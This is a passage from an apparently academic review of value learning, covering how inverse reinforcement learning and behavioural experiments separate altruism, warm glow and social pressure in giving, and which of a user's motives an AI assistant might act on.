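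Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by measuring the error differently. Rewards of +0.02 and −0.02 are numerically close, but the sign determines whether an action is worth taking. Their measure of the difference between two reward functions is therefore zero only if both rank all behaviour the same way. By this measure, no continuous model of choice, including softmax, can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, even if its choice probabilities are almost exactly right.

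For example, suppose a person chooses between giving and not giving under softmax with a precision of 1. They will give 50.5 percent of the time if giving is worth 0.02 more to them than not giving, and 49.5 percent of the time if it is worth 0.02 less. A model that is off by one percentage point can mistake one preference for the other. This is a weak reason for alarm, since the person loses little when the learner gets such a faint preference wrong.

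The finding about discount factors is more worrying because it applies to strong preferences too. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor γ of 0.91 when the person's is 0.89, and correctly works out that some action is worth 1 to the person. A reward of −90 now and +100 at the next step would fit, since −90 + 0.91 × 100 = 1. But with the person's true γ, this reward makes the action worth −90 + 0.89 × 100 = −1. Skalse and Abate prove that any error, however small, in γ or in what the learner assumes follows from people's actions can cause a large error in the reward.

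Softmax precision is different, because getting it wrong only rescales the rewards. (It did matter in the earlier example of someone paying $1 to give a stranger $3, because that formula fixed the value of the person's own dollar at 1 and so left no room for rescaling.)

These worst cases arise because the learner may choose any reward function that fits. Skalse and Abate suggest that a shorter list of candidates might avoid some of them, as long as it still includes the true reward. The learner in the warm-glow example had a very short list that omitted the true motive. Neither paper covers that mistake, since both assume the true reward is among the candidates.

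*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know what is best for them. It studies a system that watches someone who is still finding out, as many participants in public goods games seem to be. If the system knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest action, but it has no guarantee of learning how much better one action is than another. It can learn this as well if the person's behaviour approaches the softmax rule. That knowledge matters when a value learner can't repeat the usual gift and has to choose a substitute.

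Inverse reinforcement learning can still work well when new decisions resemble old ones. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. It could do so without identifying whether drivers avoided a hill to save fuel or because they disliked the climb.

### Seeing the same person with different partners

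Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what people want for themselves from their concern for others. In a group of *n* people, person *i* has the reward

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + [*w*ᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σ *r*ⱼ

where *r*ᵢ is the person's own reward, the sum adds up everyone else's, and *w*ᵢ is the person's altruism. Someone with a *w* of zero is selfish, someone with a *w* of 1 gives others' welfare the same weight as their own, and someone with a negative *w* wants others to do badly. Warm glow would be part of *r*, because it comes from the person's own act.

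In a simplified case, a person can help a colleague with a task. Helping is worth *r* + *wb* to the person, where *r* is how much they like or dislike the task itself, *w* is how much they care about the colleague, and *b* is the benefit to the colleague. A learner that knows the person's softmax precision can work out this total from how often the person helps. Suppose the total is 3 and *b* is 4. The person might enjoy the task and not care about the colleague (*r* = 3, *w* = 0), or dislike the task and care a lot (*r* = −1, *w* = 1). Watching the same two people in this situation for longer won't show which explanation is right.

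Suppose a second colleague gains only 2 from the same help, and helping this colleague is worth 2 to the person. Subtracting one total from the other gives 2*w* = 1, so *w* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.

This learner already knew how much the colleagues gained. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's problem, the learner has to infer those gains from the colleagues' behaviour, so it needs to see everyone in at least two groups. With only one group, potential shaping leaves *r* uncertain even if the learner knows every *w*. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, when there is one more person than the game has places, seeing everyone in at least two groups identifies each *w* exactly and each *r* up to a constant, provided that changing the group changes the consequences of each person's actions enough. In the best case, three groups suffice. The proof also assumes that everyone follows the softmax rule with a known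 precision and correctly anticipates how the others behave.

They tested several methods on simulated players who fitted the model. In random three-player games, the best method's squared error in *w* was 2.4 percent of the error from random guessing with data from four groups, and 35 percent with data from one. Another method, which assumes that players follow the softmax rule, as these players did, reached 5.9 percent with one group but was less reliable in four-player games.

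A second test used a simulated kitchen with three slightly hostile chefs, two of whom worked each shift. Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI and set how altruistic it was toward the other. When the AI had learned from all three pairs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner given the true rewards. When the AI used an existing method and had learned from only one pair, making it more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because it had inferred the chef's goals incorrectly.

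Changing partners is much like changing the foundation's gift in the experiment with children's books, because it changes how much good an act does without changing the pleasure of doing it. But a new colleague may also expect more or have been kinder in the past, differences that an experimenter can hold fixed. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that people know what their partners want, that their own rewards depend only on the situation and their own action, and that *w* is the same towards everyone. The last assumption conflicts with much of the evidence on reciprocity, including the experiment with dice.

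In the example with two colleagues, suppose the person's *w* is really 0.5 towards the first and zero towards the second, who was once unkind. The totals are then 3 and 1. A learner that assumes a single *w* calculates that *w* = 1 and *r* = −1. It wrongly infers that the person cares about everyone as much as themselves and dislikes a task they actually enjoy. A third colleague could reveal the mistake, because one pair of values for *w* and *r* would probably not fit three totals.

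### Limits on predicting new choices

A learner that can't identify a motive might still be able to rule out some choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated when past behaviour allows this. Their agents are AI systems that act on an internal model of the world. They assume that an observer sees each situation, the agent's decision and the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

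In one example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients, but its new patients also take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all the recorded data but differ on which treatment is better for the new patients, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

In general, suppose somebody fixes one feature of the situation at a value *z*. If the agent has no other information to act on, the observer can rule out decision *d*\* only if some other decision *d* satisfies

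*P*(*z* | *d*) *U*(*d*, *z*) > *P*(*z* | *d*\*) *U*(*d*\*, *z*) + 1 − *P*(*z* | *d*\*)

Here *P*(*z* | *d*) is how often *z* occurred when the agent chose *d*, and *U*(*d*, *z*) is the average utility in those cases. For the cases where *z* did not occur, the formula assumes the worst about *d* and the best about *d*\*.

For example, suppose a giver's recipient has $20, and that with such recipients, giving has led to an average utility of 0.9 and not giving to 0.2. If a fraction *q* of all past recipients had $20, the observer can rule out not giving only if 0.9*q* is greater than 0.2*q* + 1 − *q*, which requires *q* to be above about 59 percent. A value learner usually has less information than this observer, because it sees what people give but not how much utility they get from it.

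The threshold is so high because the past recipients with $20 may have been unusual in ways the observer can't see. If most of them were friends of the giver, for example, how the giver treated them is weak evidence of how the giver would treat a stranger who has just come into $20. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing at random which recipients get the $20 and watching what the giver does.

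## How a value learner can act before the motive is known

An experimenter can hand $20 to randomly chosen recipients and watch what a giver does, but a value learner that manages someone's donations usually can't, and it still has to make this month's donations. All four theories in the earlier table predict that the person would split $10 equally with a stranger who has nothing, so the learner can make that gift without knowing the motive. The motive matters when the theories make different predictions, as they do when the stranger already has $5 (variation A).

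### Keeping several theories

The learner can give each theory a starting weight instead of committing to one, then update the weights after every choice with the same formula that gave the probability of a student belonging to each type. Theories under which the choice was more probable gain weight.

Suppose each of the four theories starts with a weight of 25 percent and the person splits $10 equally. This choice has a probability of 1 under every theory, so the weights don't change. But a gift of $2.50 in variation A would rule out warm glow and image concern and raise the other two theories to 50 percent each.

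Until such a choice arises, the learner has to act on its starting weights. Suppose the person has also given $5 when nobody would learn of the choice, which rules out image concern. The remaining weights are 40 percent for warm glow, 30 percent for pure altruism and 30 percent for inequality aversion, perhaps because those are the shares among other people. Now suppose the stranger starts with $5. If the learner acts on the most likely theory, warm glow, it gives $5, even though the other two theories together have 60 percent of the weight and both predict $2.50.

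The learner does better by comparing how bad each gift would be under each theory. As in the earlier warm-glow example, the table gives each mistake as a dollar amount. Losing that amount from the $10 before choosing would be as bad for the person as the mistake. For inequality aversion, α and β are both 0.6.

| Gift | Warm glow (40%) | Pure altruism (30%) | Inequality aversion (30%) | Weighted average |
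|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $1.34 | $0 | $0 | $0.54 |
| $3.50 | $0.46 | $0.13 | $4.40 | $1.54 |
| $5.00 | $0 | $0.86 | $6.88 | $2.32 |

Giving $2.50 has the smallest expected loss, less than a quarter of the loss from following the likeliest theory. The weighted average of the predicted gifts, shown in the middle row, is a poor compromise because it leaves an inequality-averse person $2 behind the stranger.

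This method's weakness is that it needs a common unit for mistakes under different theories, and a theory that treats mistakes as very large can dominate the result. With 60 percent on warm glow, 30 percent on altruism and only 10 percent on inequality aversion, the method would still favor $2.50 over $5. Lost money is a natural unit, but the person's choices can't show that it is the right one. They reveal how someone with each motive ranks the gifts, but not how a mistake under one motive compares with a mistake under another.

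A worse problem arises if the true motive is not on the list. Suppose the learner considers only pure altruism and warm glow, and allows a 10 percent chance that the person mistakenly gives the amount the other theory predicts. In fact, the person responds to kindness, giving $5 to recipients who have been kind and $2.50 to the rest. Of 100 recipients who already have $5, 45 have been kind. Each gift of $2.50 multiplies the odds in favour of altruism by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each gift of $5 divides them by 9. After all 100 gifts, the odds in favour of altruism are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, even though it predicted the wrong amount for 45 of them.

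The learner could notice that an altruist should have slipped only about 10 times. It could also include a placeholder that treats both gifts as equally likely. The placeholder gives these 100 choices a probability more than 10¹⁷ times as high as altruism does, so even a tiny starting weight would expose the problem. But the placeholder doesn't specify what the person wants, so once it becomes the most probable explanation, the learner has nothing to maximise and should hand the decision back.

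### Choosing the most informative question

Instead of waiting for a revealing choice, the learner can ask for one. To compare possible questions, it needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for theories with weights *p*ₖ is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) uses this quantity to choose experiments that distinguish between models.

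Four equally likely theories have an entropy of 2 bits. Variation A leaves two theories whatever the answer, so 1 bit of entropy remains and the expected gain is 1 bit. Variation B has a one-in-four chance of identifying image concern, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise three theories remain, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore about 1.19 bits, and the expected gain is about 0.81 bits. Variation C has the same expected gain because it singles out inequality aversion in the same way.

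The learner should therefore start with A. If the person gives $2.50, it asks C, which separates inequality aversion from altruism. If the person gives $5, it asks B, which separates warm glow from image concern. Because the learner chooses its second question after seeing the first answer, it needs only two questions per person, while an experimenter who fixes the questions in advance needs all three. Starting with B would take 2.25 questions on average.

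Mistakes make the answers less informative. If the person picks the wrong one of the two predicted gifts 10 percent of the time, the gain from A falls to 0.53 bits. Someone who gives $2.50 in both A and C then has an 88 percent probability of being inequality averse.

### Adaptive questions in real experiments

*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) describes a method for choosing questions when people sometimes make mistakes in their answers. It groups each theory's predictions with altered copies that represent someone who follows the theory but occasionally slips. It then draws a line between every pair of rival groups and picks the question that should remove the most lines, giving more weight to lines between likely theories. If nobody slips, six lines connect the four theories of generosity. Variation A removes five of them whatever the answer. Variation B removes all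 six a quarter of the time and three otherwise, or 3.75 on average.

With this measure, a question can only lose value as answers come in, so the program can skip most of the recalculation, which shortens the wait for participants. The program took 0.4 seconds on average to choose among 31,626 possible questions, while one using ordinary information gain took 20 seconds.

The experiment compared six theories of how people choose between gambles by asking 57 participants 30 questions each. The best theory for 42 of them was either expected value, in which people care only about the average payoff, or one of two versions of prospect theory, in which people give losses more weight than gains and misjudge probabilities. The method was worse at telling the two versions apart. In simulations, it misclassified 41 percent of the followers of one version as followers of the other, even after 50 questions.

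DOSE, the method in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, also chooses each question based on earlier answers, but its main purpose is to measure the weights within a model. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those of established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 people in the US, with real money at stake, DOSE took less time than those methods, and its estimates of attitudes to risk and delay were more accurate and changed less over time. Because the estimates had smaller errors, they showed a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods had found.

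Neither experiment measured generosity, but both methods need only a list of theories and their predictions, so they should work for generosity too. Asking fewer questions also helps because people who face many begin to answer by rules that suit the survey rather than their lives, in some surveys after as few as seven questions.

A value learner may need to offer people choices that cost them money. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) had people choose gambles and delayed payments for somebody else, sometimes for free and sometimes at the expense of their own earnings. The free choices often failed to reveal selfish participants, because choosing well for another person cost them nothing. Estimates from the costly choices also predicted a held-out answer better. Even participants who weren't selfish chose differently when it cost them money, so a learner that only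 asks "what should I give?" may get an answer that the person would not pay for.

### Limits on experimenting with users

Participants in a laboratory experiment agree to take part, and the experimenters supply the money. A value learner that ran the same tests would spend its user's money, and some of the tests would require deception. In variation B, the user has to believe that nobody will learn about the choice, which is false if the learner is recording it. A user who knows about the recording and wants to look generous to the learner will still give $5, and so will look like a warm-glow giver.

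Users might also distort their answers to influence later questions. The BROAD experimenters told 30 of their participants that the questions depended on earlier answers and that they could exploit this. These participants earned $9.00 on average, compared with $9.44 for the others, and few reported trying. In a ten-question version, even a player who knew every possible sequence of questions could have earned only 8 percent more. This is good evidence that people don't game a short experiment for money, but weaker evidence about users who want their assistant to think well of them.

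A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the learner does, so even the most informative question may waste the user's time. Suppose the user has given $2.50 in variation A. Variation C would then yield a full bit of information, but if nobody is going to match the user's gifts, the two remaining theories may lead to the same donations. In the table of losses, the best gift has an expected loss of 54 cents, so no question can be worth more than that for a single decision. If the same decision comes up every week for a year, an answer could be worth about $28.

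These limits are reasons for the learner to ask openly about decisions it expects to make and to watch for changes that happen anyway. When an employer starts matching donations, for example, the learner gets something close to variation C without having to arrange it. But the learner didn't randomize the change, so it can't be sure that nothing else changed too.

### Predicting choices without naming a motive

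A third approach is to predict what the person would do and then do it, without deciding which motive explains it. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model. The model played the part of human participants, and they steered it with written instructions.

Many instructions can reproduce one set of results. If people in a $20 dictator game give between $6 and $9, an instruction to pick a random number in that range fits the results, but it makes no sense in a $5 game, where no one can give $6. Testing the instruction on held-back results from the $20 game would not expose the problem. Manning and Horton therefore tune the instructions on some games and test them on different ones.

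For generosity, they used Charness and Rabin's games. Each simulated person had scores from 1 to 10 for concern about efficiency, self-interest and fairness. A search program tried 20 combinations of scores for a group of three simulated people and kept the combination that best matched human choices in six dictator games. For comparison, it also tuned a group on irrelevant traits: fondness for the television comedy *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of people choosing each option, in percentage points.

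| Games | No traits | Irrelevant traits | Theory-based traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games used for tuning | 42 | no better | 20 |
| 20 two-stage games, first player | 52 | about the same | 17 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 29 | slightly better | 15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 25.9 | 26.4 | 20.6 |

The last row, on the three-player games, is the most important because the older results, which Charness and Rabin published in 2002, may have been in GPT-4o's training text. Manning and Horton wrote the three-player games themselves, registered their predictions in advance and then collected choices from 494 people. Theory-based traits still helped, but they cut the error by about a fifth, compared with roughly half or more in the older games. Even that may overstate how well the method works, because people split fairly evenly in seven of the eight new games. Guessing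 50 percent every time might have done about as well, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

A larger test, of strategic reasoning rather than generosity, did include such a guess. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games in which two players each pick a number, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. They had tuned their simulated players months earlier, on a single older game. On average, the tuned players assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as the untuned model did, 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.22 times as much as a guess that every number was equally likely.

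Because the games were a random sample, these averages hold for the whole set of 883,320. Manning and Horton stress that no statistical method can guarantee good predictions in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model. A value learner could use their solution by listing the kinds of decision it will make, drawing some at random and checking its predictions against what the user chooses. This check would cover only the kinds of decision on the list.

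Untuned language models are a poor substitute for people, and more capable models are not necessarily better substitutes. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models from Google and OpenAI at rock-paper-scissors, playing 300 rounds against simple programs with exploitable habits. The strongest models won more often than people did, and programs fitted to the choices suggested that these models tracked their opponents in more sophisticated ways. The result shows that a model can play differently from people because it is better at the game. Rock-paper-scissors involves no sharing, so the study doesn't test whether the models are more or less generous than people.

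### When a prediction is enough

The case for prediction is strongest when the learner only has to continue what a person already does. If a user gives to the same few charities every month, a program that predicts the next gift correctly will do little harm, whatever the motive. A language model can also take in details that the utility formulas omit, such as how somebody worded a request or whether the recipient was once unkind. Those details change what people give, and a learner with a short list of formulas would treat their effects as noise.

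Prediction still depends on theories of motive, however, since the simulated people did better only when their traits came from such a theory. The tuned scores also don't measure anyone's motives. One of the three simulated people has the maximum score for both self-interest and fairness, which is hard to read as a description of a person. The three were also tuned to match a group, not a particular user.

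Even if the learner correctly predicts what that user would do, doing the same may be wrong, because a good prediction includes the user's mistakes, such as sending half in a game where half isn't fair. The learner can also do things the user has never had the chance to do. Suppose the user has $10 and always gives $5 to strangers who have nothing. For $1, the learner could find a second donor who would give the stranger another $5. A pure altruist with the earlier logarithmic formula would want this, because the user could then give $2 and both would finish with $7 instead of $5. A warm-glow giver would lose the dollar and gain nothing. The user's past gifts are equally consistent with both motives, so they don't show whether the learner should pay the dollar.

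## Which motives count as what a person values

Even if a value learner knew exactly why its user gives, it would still have to decide which of the user's motives to act on. A person may give partly to help and partly because refusing feels awful, and knowing how strong each motive is doesn't settle whether a machine should give the same amount on that person's behalf. Experiments can show how much depends on the answer, but they can't provide it, because the question is about what is good for people rather than what they do.

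### The cost of being asked

Using their model of door-to-door fundraising, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that a visit for the children's hospital left a household $1.10 worse off on average, and a visit for the hurricane centre left it 44 cents worse off. These averages include households where nobody answered the door, and they count any pleasure people took in giving. Visits for the hospital did more harm, even though people liked it better, because refusing it was more unpleasant.

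According to the model, the hospital raised 72 cents per household, of which 48 cents went to the solicitor's wages. The hospital would have to do about $4.50 worth of good with each dollar left after wages to make up for what the households lost. The flyer with a box to refuse the visit cut the average loss to 56 cents. It also slightly raised the hospital's income after wages, partly because solicitors could skip some houses and reach more of the others.

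An assistant that answered such requests could also spare its user the visit. The person in the earlier example gives the hospital $8.60 at the door but would give $1.40 without pressure. An assistant that had learned from gifts at the door would give $8.60. If the user feels no pressure when the assistant replies, giving $8.60 leaves them $1.47 worse off than giving nothing, while giving $1.40 leaves them 9 cents better off.

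The case for giving $1.40 is that this person would have paid $2 to avoid the visit. But some people think they should give more than they feel like giving, and are glad when someone pushes them to. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that someone may enjoy giving when face to face with a solicitor but not when reading a flyer the day before. Their estimates would then describe the person's preferences while reading the flyer. The experiment can't show which state of mind the assistant should trust.

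### Whether warm glow belongs in welfare

Andreoni added warm glow to the donor's utility function to explain how people give, and later called it an ad hoc fix. A term can improve predictions without measuring anything that is good for the donor. Diamond's *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods* (2006) asked whether a government should count warm glow when it compares policies.

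Suppose a town stops spending $10,000 of tax money on its library and returns the money to the residents, who donate all of it to the library. The library and the residents have as much money as before. If warm glow counts, the town is now better off.

The argument for counting warm glow is that people act on their preference for it, and a government that respects their other preferences should respect this one too. Diamond objects on practical grounds that donors are not the only people who may feel it. Residents who campaigned or voted for a well-funded library may have felt a warm glow too, which the change takes away. Counting only the donors' satisfaction would make the change look better than it is.

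Diamond also points out that warm glow depends heavily on context. Residents might feel much less of it if they knew the town had cut the budget so that they could feel generous. Some of what looks like warm glow may be relief from social pressure, in which case the town could help people more by reducing the pressure. And if warm glow counts, the government should spend resources on producing it, but Diamond doubts that this would be a good use of resources.

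Whether warm glow counts as part of what a person values affects tax policy. In Diamond's model, a high earner who took an easier, lower-paid job would donate less and so expect the public good to shrink. This makes the easier job less attractive, which lets the government tax high earners more. If warm glow doesn't count, the government should therefore subsidise only high earners' donations. If it does count, subsidising everyone's donations at nearly the same rate may be best. Diamond warns against basing policy directly on the model, because it leaves out the cost of fundraising.

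An assistant has more reason than a government to count warm glow, because it acts for the donor. But it also has more control over the context in which the donor gives. Suppose it measures warm glow by adding up the logarithm of each gift in dollars. One gift of $60 scores ln 60, or about 4.1, while twelve gifts of $5 score 12 ln 5, or about 19.3. The assistant would split the $60 into twelve gifts, even though the charity gets the same amount and the user may find eleven extra thank-you messages ridiculous.

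Diamond's last objection, which comes from the economist Peter Hammond, is that counting donors' warm glow can count the same benefit twice. A government already counts the benefit to the people who use the library, and donors may feel the glow because those people benefit. This objection applies more clearly to altruism than to pure warm glow.

### Counting one person's good twice

Suppose a planner divides $10 between two people, giving *x* to A and *y* to B, and wants the largest sum of their utilities. Each person's own interest is the logarithm of their money, and B cares only about B's own interest. The table shows how the division depends on A's feelings about B.

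| A's attitude to B | Sum of utilities | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | ln *x* + ln *y* | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cares half as much about B as about themselves | ln *x* + 1.5 ln *y* | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Wishes B ill, with the same strength | ln *x* + 0.5 ln *y* | $6.67 | $3.33 |

In the second row, B's interest counts once because B cares about it and another half because A does. A therefore loses $1 by being kind, and would have gained $1.67 by bearing B ill will. A is worse off than with an equal split even if we include A's altruism. With $4 for A and $6 for B, A's utility is ln 4 + 0.5 ln 6, or about 2.28. It would be about 2.41 with the equal split that the planner would choose if it ignored A's altruism.

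If A and B cared equally about each other, the planner would again split the money equally. Double counting changes the division when some people are better liked than others.

### Leaving some preferences out

One response is to leave certain preferences out of the sum. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010, first published in 1986) begins with the problem that some preferences are too perverse to deserve respect. Someone who looks only at amounts of utility can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging that person's sadism. Goodin's reason for excluding some preferences is that the decision to add up people's preferences already limits which ones can sensibly count. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the reasons philosophers and economists have given for such exclusions.

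John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, argued that our obligations to one another rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt somebody else. He therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the motives that count. He at first counted altruism towards family and friends, but later agreed with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that it should be left out too.

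Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. If external preferences count, what people get depends partly on how much others like or respect them. Dworkin thought this violated the equal treatment that makes utilitarianism attractive, and called it a form of double counting.

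The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences is a form of undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. In the example, A and B each have their own set of preferences, and the planner counts each set once. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to prove, but still supports excluding external preferences because they can themselves deny others equal concern.

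Excluding altruism can also produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose A is B's parent and cares twice as much about B's interest as about their own, so A's utility is ln *x* + 2 ln *y*. A planner who ignores A's altruism splits the money equally and gives B $5, although both A and B would prefer B to have $6.67.

Chang would give priority to what everyone prefers and apply the exclusion only when people's preferences conflict. Chang also criticises Dworkin for excluding even the moral and altruistic preferences that people have about their own lives. Under that rule, taken literally, a planner should discourage people who recycle out of conviction from doing so, because their satisfaction would not count. Chang would let people act on their moral views in their own lives but not impose them on others.

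This distinction works well for a value learner. An assistant that spends one user's own money isn't adding up different people's preferences, so it has no reason to discount the user's altruism. Double counting becomes a problem when a system divides a family's budget or learns from many people's ratings, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such ratings may measure different things. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but they may not think it should once they consider the law and authors' rights.

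The wording of a question about sharing money matters in the same way. If a system asks people which division they prefer overall, their answers already include their concern for others, so adding up the answers can count some people's interests twice. The system can avoid this by asking each person which division would be best for them personally.

Malice is a problem even with a single user. A user might pay to reduce the payoff of someone who was ahead, as many of the Swiss adults studied by Epper and colleagues did. If the motive is envy, Harsanyi would give it no weight. But the motive could also be a belief in equal shares that the user would still hold after reflection. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking people to pay to close a gap between two strangers, which someone motivated only by envy would refuse.

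### What a value learner should aim at

A learner that aims to satisfy its user's revealed preferences tries to do what the user would have chosen. It needs to distinguish altruism from warm glow only where the two predict different gifts, and it needs a model of choice noise so that it doesn't copy the user's mistakes. But it doesn't need to determine whether having each motive makes the user better off.

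This target is not fully definite, because a person's choices can suggest conflicting preferences. Someone might give $8.60 to a fundraiser at the door and also tick a box to opt out of the next visit. A learner that records only the gift would infer that the person wants to give, but if it also records the opt-out, it would infer that the person wants to be left alone.

Harsanyi preferred to aim at what people would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. To work this out, a learner has to know *why* a person values something. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that ordinary utility functions don't capture these reasons. They can show that someone values both being vaccinated and not having flu, but not that the person values vaccination because it prevents flu.

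Donations have the same structure, since an altruist values a gift only as a means of helping. If the charity wastes its money, a well-informed altruist would stop giving, but a warm-glow giver might not. A learner with this target therefore has to distinguish altruism from warm glow, and both from social pressure and mistakes. It may not need to measure how much a label or an extra option changes the user's choices if it can show the user both versions and ask which choice they stand by.

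Better information doesn't always settle which preference an AI should serve. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe it is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice or adaptation to bad circumstances, and the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. If a user becomes less generous over several years without learning anything new about the charities, more facts won't settle which level of generosity the assistant should follow. An assistant that serves only current preferences might also change them in undesirable ways.

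Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their roles instead. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do, and society would have to work out and agree on what that is. In their account, a good assistant doesn't claim certainty about what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It respects the values behind a request and may refuse to harm others. It still learns the user's preferences, but uses them as information about how to help rather than as a quantity to maximise.

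When the hospital asks for money, such an assistant could pass on the request without the pressure, say what it knows about the charity and let the user choose the amount. It would often not need to know exactly how much weight the user puts on altruism and on warm glow, because it could ask when the difference mattered. It would still have to recognise social pressure, and before agreeing to lower anyone's payoff, it would have to tell whether the user was motivated by malice or by a belief in equal shares.

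The designers would also need to measure norms for assistants separately. Krupka and Weber's ratings cover people dividing money themselves, and raters may judge a machine acting for someone else by different standards.

The role-based approach is the most practical of the three while motives remain uncertain, because it lets the assistant act reasonably without knowing what they are. But it doesn't remove the disagreement about what people value. If the user is unavailable, the assistant can't work out from a norm of respecting the user's values whether to send the hospital $1.40 or $8.60. Someone has to choose a default, and people who see social pressure as a useful reminder of duty will choose a different one from people who see it as a nuisance.
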